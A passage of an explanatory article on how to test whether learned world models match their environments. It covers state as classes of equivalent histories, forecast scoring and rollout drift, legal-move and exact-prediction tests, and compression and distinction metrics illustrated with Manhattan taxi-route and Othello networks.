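# How to test whether a learned world model's predictions match the world it models

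## What is a learned world model, and what counts as a match?

A learned world model is a neural network, or part of one, that predicts what will happen next in an environment from what has happened so far and, usually, an action that an agent might take. The environment may be a board game, a street network, a physics simulation or the scene in front of a robot's camera. Engineers use these models to compare actions before a machine carries them out, and to generate interactive video and artificial experience for training robots and game-playing programs. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed a similar idea in 1943, that people and animals carry working models of the world in their heads and use them to anticipate events.

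The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, points out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its frames look, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) judges it by whether an agent performs better with it. Two papers may therefore both report progress on world models but measure different things. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast the results of actions and support decisions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic images or sound and need not respond to actions. In the broad sense, a world model is anything that has learned to predict how an environment behaves. This includes both kinds, as well as networks that nobody set out to build as world models.

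### Models built to simulate, and models found inside other networks

Some networks, called world models, are built solely to predict an environment. Their input is a history, the sequence of observations and actions received so far. A world model summarizes this history in some of its activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes for any input. This summary is the latent state. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) describes two learned functions. The first, φ, turns the history h into a latent state z = φ(h). The second gives the probabilities of the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action. A system can apply the second function repeatedly, each time to its own last output, to produce an open-loop rollout, which is a prediction many steps long that no new observation corrects.

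A planning program can use a learned model to predict the outcomes of several courses of action and pick the best one. The model can leave out some of what an observer would see. Kim places designs on a scale. At one end are models whose latent state must contain enough information to reconstruct the image. At the other end are systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program whose latent state only has to preserve what matters for the value of a position. Comparing images would be a poor test of MuZero because it was never trained to produce them.

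Video generators, by contrast, predict the frames themselves, and some also take actions as input. Their output is easy to view but hard to judge. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), warns that a generator may produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable as a simulator, because it loses track of what is out of sight. For example, every frame may look right even when a ball rolls behind a box and never comes out.

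A network can also learn an implicit world model, which is structure of an environment that it picks up while training on another task. In the best-known case, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network only to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello, a board game. The network was never shown a board, but the researchers could work out the position of the pieces from its activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions of taxi rides in Manhattan and tested how much of the street map the networks had recovered. The same may happen on a larger scale in language models. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that their training text is full of events, actions and consequences, so predicting the next word may teach them something about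 how environments respond.

In a system built for planning, the designers decided where the model sits and what input it receives, so tests need to establish how good it is. In the Othello network, researchers first had to find out whether there was a model of the board at all. In both cases the answer can change during training, so researchers save copies of the network at intervals, called checkpoints, and can run the same test on early and late ones.

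### Why the network's variables carry no names

A world model's training objective scores its predictions, and many arrangements of the latent state give the same predictions. Training therefore doesn't require one number in the latent state to equal a ball's position and another its speed, so the model can't reliably be checked by matching each number to a physical quantity.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for a simple class of worlds. The true state is a list of numbers z, and after an action a, the next state is Az + Ba + random noise, where A and B are fixed matrices. The network receives only an observation, which is an unknown and possibly very complicated function of z that loses no information. It must learn an encoder, which turns observations into latent states, and a predictor, which forecasts the next latent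 state. The loss is the average squared distance between the forecast and the encoder's output for the next observation.

Suppose the encoder recovers z and the predictor computes Az + Ba. The only remaining error is the noise, and no network can do better. Now let Q be any rotation of the state space, and suppose a second encoder produces Qz instead. Its predictor can undo the rotation, apply A, reapply the rotation and add QBa. The forecast is then Q(Az + Ba), and the remaining error is the rotated noise. Rotation preserves lengths, so the loss is the same. If z held a position and a speed, in suitable units, a 45-degree rotation would produce two numbers that each mix position and speed equally. This network would fail an entry-by-entry comparison with z, even though its forecasts are as good as possible.

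A rotation is the favourable case. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the learned state differs from the true state by at most a rotation, provided that the states follow a bell-shaped distribution, the useful signal is strong enough in every direction, and the actions in the data vary enough in any given state. Without extra assumptions, latent variables in general cannot be recovered from observations that depend on them nonlinearly. Whether a method recovers the state can also depend on the data alone. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) examines a training method in which a network predicts its own encoding of the next observation rather than the pixels. On one simulated physical system, the method could recover the state up to a linear map when the data covered the possible states evenly, but not when the data came from an agent pursuing goals, which spent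 its time in a small region of those states.

Some researchers pursue the stronger aim of recovering the individual variables. *DSReg* (2026) is one example, but even when it succeeds, the variables come back in an unknown order and some may have their signs flipped. A person still has to work out which number is, for example, the speed. The large networks now in use can't be checked this way, because nobody can write down their environments as a short list of variables to compare with.

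### State as a class of equivalent histories

The network and the environment can be compared because both relate histories to futures. This relation is enough to define state, which is the least one must know about the present to predict the future as well as the whole history allows. Two histories are equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other, and a state is a class of equivalent histories.

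Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) worked out this definition for random processes in *Computational Mechanics* and called such classes causal states. They proved that a history's class predicts the future as well as the full history does, that no simpler summary predicts as well, and that the classes are unique in this respect. The definition does not specify what the states are made of.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small world in which an agent moves along a row of positions. In the version with five positions, the agent starts at position 1 and at each step outputs one of three words, "left", "stay" or "right". It cannot step off either end, so "left" never occurs at position 1 and "right" never occurs at position 5. It chooses among the legal moves at random, with equal probability. An observer, or a network in training, receives only the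 words.

After the history "right", the agent is at position 2. After "right, right, left", it has moved to 2, then to 3, then back to 2. The two histories are equivalent because any continuation, of any length, is equally likely after either one.

After either "right" or "right, right", which leads to position 3, any of the three words can come next, with the same probabilities. But "left, left" can follow "right, right" and not "right", because the second step would leave the row. The two histories are therefore not equivalent, though the difference appears only when we look two moves ahead.

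The argument never requires looking at the agent. An observer with a large enough archive of move sequences could sort histories by the longest unbroken run of "left" that ever comes directly after them. That run has zero moves at position 1, one at position 2, and so on up to four at position 5. This sorts the more than 10⁴³ legal histories of 100 moves into five classes. The numbers 1 to 5 are convenient labels for those classes, but any other five labels would do. The same idea is long established in formal language theory. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two distinct states of a rule-governed system without superfluous states, some sequence of moves is allowed from one and forbidden from the other. Vafa, Chen and colleagues base their tests on this theorem.

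The definition depends on which futures count. Kim stresses that a latent state can be good enough to predict observations but too poor to choose actions. For example, two rooms may look and behave alike to a robot's camera, though only one charges its battery. A model that merges them can still predict the images correctly, but a plan based on it may leave the robot with an empty battery. For a system that acts, the definition should therefore count rewards among the observations and cover the futures under every action the agent could take, including those it never took in the data. When part of the environment is hidden, the best available summary of a history is a belief state, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states.

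### Predictions, grouping and mechanism

Given this definition of state, a claim that a model matches its world can mean at least three things. The model may make the same predictions, so that its forecast after a given history agrees with what the environment can do. It may group histories the same way, responding alike to equivalent histories and differently to others. Or it may work by the same mechanism, holding the state in its activations, changing it with each action as the environment would, and computing its forecast from that state. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, as the row of five positions shows.

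A common test checks whether a model's top prediction is a legal move, but a program can pass it without tracking the state of the world. For example, if "stay" is legal at every position, a program that always answers "stay" gets a perfect score without keeping any record of where the agent is. Vafa, Chen and colleagues give a less artificial-looking example, a variant of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of all board states, even though it keeps no record of the board.

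Requiring exactly the right next moves after every possible history narrows the gap. The same researchers prove that a model that meets this requirement also permits exactly the right continuations of any length. Such a model cannot confuse two states in its output, but it can still split one state into several. Shalizi and Crutchfield show that any summary that predicts as well as the causal states must either coincide with them or subdivide them, apart from cases of probability zero. On the row, a model could keep one record for "position 2, arrived by moving" and another for "position 2, arrived by staying", and its predictions would be faultless. But if it had to learn something new about position 2, such as that there is a door, from examples of only one kind, nothing in its records would lead it to apply that to the other kind.

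Two models can both get the predictions and the grouping right and still use different mechanisms. One program for the row keeps a running position and updates it after every word. Another waits until the end, counts the "right"s, subtracts the "left"s and adds one. Both give the same position on every legal history. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) examines this difference in transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer handles all items of a sequence in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so it is not naturally suited to a long chain of updates. The paper considers a row on which a move against the end is allowed and has no effect. Simple counting fails on this row, because "left, right" from position 1 leads to position 2 but the count gives 1. The paper constructs a transformer that instead detects the nearest contact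 with an end, for all steps in parallel. This transformer needs only two layers for a row of any length and any number of moves, though the layers grow wider as the row and the sequence get longer.

In their experiments, ordinary training also led shallow transformers to similar shortcuts in many small rule-governed worlds. The networks did well on data like their training data but poorly on other data, including sequences of unfamiliar length. The counting program is as correct as the updating one, so a different mechanism is not a fault in itself. But it makes agreement on tested histories weaker evidence of agreement on untested ones.

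### A map from activations to the world

Applying the standard of mechanism requires a definition of when a network contains a state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) provides one. It divides the network into a first part that turns an input into activations and a second part that turns the activations into an output. It then compares the activations with a simplified description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. The activations contain a world model if a simple function maps them to that description. For the vacuum cleaner, applying the function to the activations produced by a camera image from the living room must give the same position as marking the robot's location on the plan directly.

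The function has to be simple because a sufficiently elaborate one could work out the robot's place by itself from almost any record of the camera image, so its success would be little evidence about the network. Researchers usually allow only a linear function, which is a weighted sum of activations. They find it by training a probe, a small separate model that estimates a chosen quantity from the network's activations. The description of the world must also be simple, or at least understandable to a person.

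Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could get the description straight from the input. In the row of five positions, for example, the position is one plus the number of "right"s minus the number of "left"s, which is a weighted sum of the input. A linear map from activations to the position number would therefore not show that the network had learned anything. If the description instead consists of five yes-or-no entries, one for each position, no weighted sum of the moves yields it, and the same network might pass. The result can therefore depend on the description, which the tester has to choose before running the test.

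Li and colleagues call a world model emergent if the output does not simply contain it either. The row meets this condition because the ideal forecast is the same at positions 2, 3 and 4, one third for each word, so nobody could read the position from the output. A world model is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked the mood of the review, and the network wrote negative text when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. Such a deliberate edit is called an internal intervention. Finally, a world model may be local, operating only for some inputs, which Li and colleagues think is the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems.

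The definition requires only approximate equality throughout, so a network can satisfy it and still use crude rules of thumb alongside its world model. The paper leaves the effects of actions for later work. The definition therefore covers only part of a matching mechanism. It requires the network to represent the world's state and use it, but not to update that state in the same way the world changes.

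Behavioural definitions depend only on a model's outputs. Vafa, Chen and colleagues say a model has recovered a world if, after every history, it permits exactly the continuations the world permits. This kind of definition and one based on the network's internals can give opposite results. A program that looked up the correct next boards of tic-tac-toe in an enormous table of move sequences would meet the behavioural definition, but Li and colleagues find it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game. A linear probe read the current intersection from the taxi networks' activations in more than 90% of cases, yet the networks failed the behavioural definition because they often permitted different continuations after two routes to the same place.

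Each side has an objection to the other. Vafa, Chang and colleagues note that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and that reading them does not show which one governs the network's behaviour. The causal condition answers this only for the edits that someone has tried. In reply to the behavioural view, Li and colleagues say that the disputes in the field are about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will extend beyond the test data. A behavioural definition that covers every history leaves no room for such doubts. But no one can test every history, since even five positions allow too many, and a tester who has sampled a few thousand needs some other reason to trust the model on the rest.

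## Does accurate prediction show that the structure is right?

The most common test of a world model compares its forecasts with what then happens in the environment. Researchers score the forecasts on histories held out of training, so that the model can't have memorized them. A bad score on histories that matter shows that the model differs from the environment, but a good score is much weaker evidence that its structure is right, because models with quite different structures can score nearly the same.

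### Scoring a forecast

When the next observation comes from a fixed list, such as the words of a language or the moves of a game, the usual score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one third gives a loss of about 1.10, and a probability of 0 gives an infinite loss. Researchers average the loss over many held-out steps.

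The lowest possible average loss is usually above zero, because the environment is partly random. On the row of five positions, an observer who always knows where the agent is assigns each legal move a probability of 1/2 at the ends and 1/3 elsewhere. In the long run the agent spends 4/13 of its time at the ends, so the observer's average loss is about 0.974. A forecaster that ignores the history and always predicts the overall frequencies, 5/13 for "stay" and 4/13 for each of the other words, has an average loss of about 1.093. The difference of 0.119 is the penalty for knowing nothing about where the agent is. On a row of 1,000 positions, the agent is rarely at an end, so a forecaster that always assigns 1/3 to each word comes within about 0.0005 of the lowest possible average loss.

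The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average amount by which a model's log loss exceeds the ideal forecaster's. Testers can compute it only when they know the true probabilities. Nobody knows the ideal forecaster's log loss for text or video, so testers can use log loss to rank models there, but not to measure how far the best one is from the truth.

The usual score for continuous quantities is squared error. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Its state lists position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn, and an action lists the four motor forces. The squared error here is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next states, averaged over recorded flights. Forecasting the average outcome minimises this score, but that outcome may never occur. For example, if a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left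 or right, the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error leaves it on the ridge.

A model can avoid this by predicting a spread of futures with probabilities, and a tester can then check its calibration. When a calibrated model gives an event a 30% chance, the event happens about 30% of the time. For a continuous quantity, its 90% ranges contain the true value nine times in ten. Calibration is a weak requirement by itself. The forecaster that ignores the history is perfectly calibrated on the row, because "stay" comes up five times in thirteen, as it predicts. Log loss rewards both calibration and distinguishing one situation from another.

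The choice of distance matters too. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an environment that raises or lowers a number by c₁ at random, and a model that does the same with c₂. If the two constants differ, the KL divergence is infinite whether the difference is tiny or huge, because the model assigned zero probability to what happened. They prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one forecast into the other. In this example, it equals the difference between c₁ and c₂.

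Some models predict only their own next latent state, and a low error in these models may be worthless. Rao and colleagues point out that an encoder could map every input to nearly the same latent state, which would make forecasting trivial. They therefore add a training penalty that keeps the latent states spread out. They also train a separate readout that converts latent states into position, velocity and the other physical quantities, so that they can compare the forecasts with the drone's actual state.

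### One step and many steps

In a one-step test, the model receives the true history before every forecast, whereas in an open-loop rollout it receives that history only once and then predicts from its own outputs. From the second step of a rollout on, the model starts from a slightly wrong state, so its errors accumulate.

A short argument limits how fast the total can grow. Suppose that a forecast from a correct state is never off by more than e. Suppose also that if the model starts from two states a distance d apart, its forecasts are at most L × d apart. L is then the amplification per step. Write E(h) for the error after h steps. Two things separate the forecast at step h from the truth. The model started from the wrong place, which contributes at most L × E(h − 1), and it would have been off by up to e even from the right place. So:

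E(h) ≤ L × E(h − 1) + e

This gives at most e after one step, e(1 + L) after two and e(1 + L + L²) after three. After h steps the sum is e(L^h − 1)/(L − 1), or h × e when L is 1.

With e = 0.01, the limit after 50 steps is 0.5 if L = 1 and about 11.6 if L = 1.1. If L = 0.9, each step shrinks the earlier errors, so the total never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout.

Asadi and colleagues proved this bound for environments with random outcomes, using the Wasserstein distance. They also showed that L can be the smaller of the model's amplification and the environment's. In deterministic linear systems, the error can reach the bound.

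Drift therefore depends partly on the environment. Suppose that an environment multiplies every difference by 1.1 at each step, and that a model has exactly the right law except for a constant offset of 0.01 at each step. After 50 steps, this nearly correct model's rollout is off by 11.6. In an environment that damps differences, a much cruder model may stay close to the truth however long the rollout. A large open-loop error is therefore poor evidence of a wrong structure unless the tester also knows the one-step error and how strongly the environment amplifies small differences. A tester with a simulator can easily measure this amplification by running it from two slightly different states and seeing how far apart the runs end up.

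The bound also requires more information than testers usually have. The limit e must hold for every state and action, but a held-out average covers only the situations in the data. A drifting rollout can enter states that the data never covered, where the one-step error may be much larger. Some environments also have no useful L. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points in particular to tasks with a lot of physical contact, where the dynamics change abruptly. For example, a difference of a millimetre in a gripper's position can make it knock a cup over instead of catching it.

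### How far current models drift

The cleanest way to measure drift is to replay recorded actions. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) started a driving model from the same states as 512 recorded trajectories and gave it the same actions. The predicted latent states and rewards stayed close to the recorded ones over short horizons but drifted from them as the rollouts got longer.

The length of the rollout can also decide which model looks better. *HaM-World* (2026) compared its own model with an established one, TD-MPC2, on four simulated control tasks. On Reacher, a task with a simulated arm, the new model's squared error after three steps was 1.28, against 3.34 for TD-MPC2. After seven steps the errors were close, at 3.68 and 3.42, and after twenty they were 14.05 and 3.68. The new model had the lower error on all four tasks at three and five steps, and on none at twenty. TD-MPC2's error hardly grew,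 but it started high, so a flat error curve may just mean that a model was bad from the start. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in interactive video models, where a system called Happy Oyster had the third-lowest drift in image quality and also the third-lowest image quality.

In *WorldProbe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested ten video world models in more than 1,600 rollouts of up to three minutes. A program steered the camera in response to what each model generated, and a vision-language model rated single frames from 0 to 10 for their geometry, objects and richness. The ratings fell over time for all ten models, at rates from about 0.9 to about 5.6 points a minute. A separate score for visual quality fell for nine of the ten.

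These ratings aren't strictly prediction errors, because the streets and rooms are invented and there is no recording to compare the frames with. A frame can get the highest rating and still show the wrong place. When the camera returned to a spot from a new direction, the models often produced an entirely different scene.

How much drift matters depends on what the model is used for, and less accurate prediction doesn't always do harm. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), training on mismatched observations cut prediction accuracy by 15.3–61.6% but changed first-attempt success by at most 2.75%.

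### The legal-next-move test

In games and other worlds with explicit rules, researchers often measure only the share of the model's top predictions that are legal. The taxi networks, for example, scored almost 100% on this measure.

This test ignores the other legal moves and all the probabilities. The program that always answers "stay" on the row of five positions passes it, but its log loss would become infinite the first time the agent moved.

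Vafa, Chen and colleagues use the example of cumulative Connect Four, a variant with 1,000 discs per column. Random guessing does so well in this game because every column is a legal choice in any state with no full column, and about 99.3% of states have none. A state is a list of seven column heights, each with 1,001 possible values, so this share is (1000/1001)⁷.

Looking a few moves further ahead would hardly help. For example, any sequence of moves that is legal on an empty board but illegal on a board with a single disc in the first column has to fill that column, which takes at least 1,000 moves.

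Real networks have the same problem in a milder form. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on chess games. On test games, the networks with the largest training sets made legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time. A program then played white against each network, and at every turn it looked for the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

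One network was trained by next-token prediction on ten million random games. The attack forced it into an illegal move in 97.2% of games, each of which began with a different ten-move opening from the training data. When white instead played the legal moves to which the network gave the highest probability, the network made an illegal move in 17.2% of games. The network was the same, so the difference came entirely from the choice of histories.

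A network trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust. The same attack succeeded in about 38% of games from familiar openings, but in 86.4% after 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that training on good games concentrates a network's predictions on a few strong moves and keeps play in familiar positions, so gaps in its knowledge of the rules rarely show.

Attacks like this find failures that ordinary test games miss, but they still check only whether the model's moves are legal, so no opponent could make the program that says "stay" fail.

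### Exact and nearly exact prediction

A stricter version of the test requires what Vafa, Chen and colleagues call exact next-token prediction. After every legal history, the model must give a positive probability to every legal move and zero to every illegal one. They prove that a model meets this standard if and only if it has recovered the rules, meaning that it permits every legal continuation of any length and no illegal ones.

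A continuation is legal when each of its moves is legal at its turn, and the model can produce it when each move has a positive probability at its turn. If the model's next-move predictions are exact, these two conditions agree at every move, so they agree for the whole continuation. Conversely, a single move is a continuation of length one, so a model that gets all continuations right also gets every next move right.

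The argument holds only if predictions are exact after every history. A score of 99% is an average over histories, and the missing 1% may include every case that reveals anything about the state. In cumulative Connect Four, the random guesser can be wrong only when some column is full. Those are also the only boards on which the legal next moves reveal anything about the position, so they are the only ones where a tester could tell a model of the game from a guess. With taller and taller columns, a model can therefore come as close as one likes to exact prediction without recovering any of the game's structure.

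A tester also has to choose a probability below which a move counts as forbidden, because most sequence networks give every token at least a tiny probability. Vafa, Chen and colleagues used 1%. Balogh and Jelasity add that no learner can be sure of reaching exactness from legal examples alone, a result that goes back to E. Mark Gold in 1967. They test only whether a model always produces something legal, because that is possible in theory.

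*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a more hopeful result for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. It proves that optimizing next-token prediction yields a model whose longer continuations also resemble real ones. For held-out documents from the same source as the training data, no algorithm of limited size that inspects the next k tokens can distinguish the model's continuation from the true one. The required network size grows with k, but only polynomially.

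A model that predicts single steps well can therefore also learn real long-range structure, but the guarantee applies to histories drawn from the training distribution. The chess attacks use legal histories that almost never occur in that distribution, so they don't contradict the guarantee. A small prediction error is a reason to trust the model on similar histories, but how far that trust extends is an open question.

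### Structures that a low error leaves open

Networks with low error can also differ a lot internally. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with a widely used type of last step. Such a network turns the input into one vector and has another vector for each possible output. The better an output's vector lines up with the input's, the higher its probability. If two of these networks give identical probabilities for every input, and their vectors vary in enough directions, then a linear map turns one network's vectors into the other's.

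This no longer holds when the probabilities are only nearly identical. The researchers construct pairs of networks whose KL divergence shrinks towards zero while their input vectors stay far from any linear relation. They do this by making the output vectors very long, so that both networks give almost all the probability to the same output. Which other outputs come closest can still differ completely between the networks, because those probabilities are too small to affect the score. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives an example in which the divergence is only about 0.002 but the two sets of output vectors are dissimilar. Nielsen and colleagues also found that some image classifiers trained in the ordinary way had similar accuracy but substantially different internal representations.

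How strongly a low error suggests that the structure is right also depends on which data the tester holds out. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built worlds of 1,024 numbered states in which the actions obey a rule. In one of them, the action R always undoes the action L. They trained networks on paths made from 95% of the transitions. The remaining 5% followed logically from the rule and the training transitions. For example, if L leads from state 2 to state 1, then R must lead from 1 to 2.

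Networks trained in the usual way, to predict each next state from all the earlier ones, fitted the transitions in their training data but did no better than chance on the implied ones. A test on new paths through familiar transitions would have shown almost no error. In 64% of their mistakes, the networks answered as if two different actions had the same effect, although the training data contradicted this at almost every state.

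Hiding the intermediate states during training, so that the networks had to combine several actions internally, raised average accuracy on the implied transitions to 96% for three kinds of rule. Accuracy stayed at chance for a fourth kind, in which repeating an action a certain number of times leads back to the start. Accuracy also depended on how many rounds of inference a transition required. A transformer trained on two-step paths got 95% right when one round was enough and 49% when it took two.

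Detkov and Thomson repeated the test with images from a simulated building, where stepping right undoes stepping left and the order of two steps usually makes no difference. Ordinary training gave about 50% accuracy on the held-out transitions, but this may not reflect even partial knowledge of the geometry, because shifting the pixels of the current image gave 41% for one rule and 44% for the other. When the researchers trained networks to predict the next state's number instead of its image, so that visual likeness could not help, accuracy fell to chance.

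## Does the model treat histories that lead to the same situation alike?

When many situations allow the same next moves, testing single moves can't show whether a model keeps track of its situation. A tester can compare which sequences of several moves the model permits after two different histories. The model should permit exactly the same sequences after both histories if they lead to the same situation, and should differ on at least one sequence if they don't. Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned these two requirements into scores for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

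### The boundary between two states

The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that such a continuation exists for every pair of different states, but it may be long. On the row of five positions, "left, left" is possible from position 3 but not from position 2, and "right, right, right" is possible from position 2 but not from position 3. Each is the shortest continuation of its kind, but longer ones, such as "right, left, left, left", also separate the two positions.

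Vafa and colleagues call the set of such continuations the Myhill–Nerode boundary. The boundary of state q₁ against state q₂ contains every sequence of moves that is legal from q₁ but becomes illegal from q₂ only at its last move. For example, "left, left" is in the boundary of position 3 against position 2, but "left, left, stay" is not, because from position 2 it already becomes illegal at the second move.

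Sequences that are legal from both states form the interior, so they can't distinguish the two states. The interior can be enormous. For one pair of boards in cumulative Connect Four, the shortest boundary sequence has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves don't distinguish the boards.

A tester can also define a boundary for the model, using only its outputs. A continuation is in the model's boundary of history h₁ against history h₂ if the model permits it after h₁ but not after h₂, and permits all its shorter beginnings after both. As in the test of exact prediction, the model permits a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above some threshold, normally 1%.

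### Compression and distinction

Compression precision tests pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary for such a pair is empty, so anything in the model's boundary is an error. A pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. For example, "right" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2. If a model permits "left, left" after "right, stay" but not after "right", this pair scores 0.

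The two distinction scores use pairs of histories, h₁ and h₂, that lead to different states. Distinction recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model permits after h₁ and forbids after h₂. Distinction precision is the share of continuations in the model's own boundary that are legal after h₁ and illegal after h₂.

The history "right, right" leads to position 3, and "right" leads to position 2. For continuations of up to three moves, the true boundary between them consists of "left, left", "stay, left, left" and "left, stay, left". Suppose a model correctly permits the first two only after "right, right", but permits "left, stay, left" after both histories. Its recall is 2/3. Suppose it also permits "right, right, right" and "right, stay, right" only after "right, right". Both are mistakes, because "right, right, right" leaves the row from position 3, and "right,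 stay, right" is legal from either position. Only two of the four sequences in the model's boundary are then correct, so its precision is 1/2.

A good compression score means little by itself. A program that permits every word after every history has perfect compression because its boundary is always empty, but its distinction recall is zero. A model can also have the opposite fault, distinguishing different states but treating histories that lead to the same state as if they led to different ones.

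### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built their main test from records of New York taxi rides in early 2014. The records give only where each ride began and ended, so the researchers generated the routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence lists the origin, the destination and the compass direction of every move, and finishes with an end-of-ride marker.

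The researchers made three training sets. The first contained the shortest route for each ride, 2.9 million sequences. For the second, they added simulated random traffic delays to the streets and recomputed the shortest routes under 50 different sets of delays, which gave 31 million sequences. The third contained 91 million random walks through the streets. The network they analysed for the first set had 89.3 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the networks for the other two had 1.5 billion each.

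A state in this world consists of the current intersection and the destination. To test compression, the researchers chose a state at random and took two random walks of equal length backwards from it, which gave two histories that end in that state. They then sampled 30 continuations from the network after one history and checked whether the network permitted all of them after the other. If it rejected any, the pair scored 0. Thirty samples can miss a continuation that the network would reject, so the published compression scores are upper limits.

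| Training routes | Legal turns | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

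The shortest-route network found the shortest way 97% of the time between origins and destinations it had not seen paired in training, but it treated only one in ten pairs of equivalent histories alike. The random-walk network almost always distinguished different states, but it failed half the compression tests. It passed every one when the researchers checked only the next move, so its inconsistencies appear only further along the route.

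The three training sets differ in size as well as in type of route, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of random routes. But size alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the network trained on routes with delays had about 14 times as much training text and 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-route network, and its compression was no better.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the maps that the networks' routes imply. Their program starts with the real intersections and no streets, then follows each generated route and adds real streets for as long as the route is legal. Where a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the program adds a false street to whichever nearby intersection lets the route continue longest. In the main version, an intersection can have at most four streets, each in a different direction, and no street can span more than half a mile.

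The researchers ran this program on 6,400 routes from the random-walk network, between randomly chosen points. The map it produced contained streets marked as running northwest that headed east, and others that would need flyovers across the streets below. A network with a perfect map could also produce some false streets if it made occasional random errors, so the researchers took correct routes and introduced random errors at the network's own error rate. The resulting map looked much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors don't explain the network's false streets.

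### Driving with detours

The researchers used detours to test whether these inconsistencies affect the routes a network produces. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-route network's routes were valid. This fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. For the random-walk network, 97% of routes were still valid when they replaced half of the turns, and 74% when they replaced three quarters.

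When 1% of turns were replaced at random, a single detour seems to have been enough to ruin most of the routes that had one. The shortest routes held out for testing average about 39 turns, so only about a third of routes would include a replaced turn, and nearly a third of routes failed. A random turn creates a history that no shortest-route data would contain, and the network can continue correctly only if it still has the current location right.

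More recent networks do better, partly because of longer training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random-walk data for six passes, compared with one by Vafa and colleagues. With ordinary next-move training, compression was 0.65, and 85% of routes were valid when detours replaced three quarters of the turns.

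Their own method adds a small second network, trained to predict the main network's next latent state from its current one and the next turn. The second network doesn't receive earlier turns as input, so training encourages the latent state to contain everything needed for later predictions. Compression rose to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95%. The reconstructed map still contained false streets, but they were sparse and mostly local.

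Among the networks in the same experiments, the compression score was a poor guide to which one handled detours best. A network trained with another method, JTP, had a compression score of only 0.32, but 87% of its routes stayed valid after detours, slightly more than for the ordinary network, whose compression score was 0.65. A network trained to predict several future turns at once also reached 95%, with a compression score of 0.64. All of these networks made legal turns 100% of the time on the ordinary test.

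*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies compression and distinction to a network's internals. It compares two prompts by dividing the number of neurons active in both by the number active in either. This ratio should be high when the prompts lead to the same state and low when they lead to different states, and the paper reports both results for transformers that write out intermediate steps. Overlapping neurons are evidence that a network responds similarly to equivalent histories, but they don't show that it permits the same continuations after them.

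### Othello games and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello networks that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained, one on games between tournament players and the other on computer-generated games. Both had done well on tests of legal moves and on probes of the board. The tournament network scored 0.00 on compression precision, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall. The network trained on computer-generated games scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 on the same measures.

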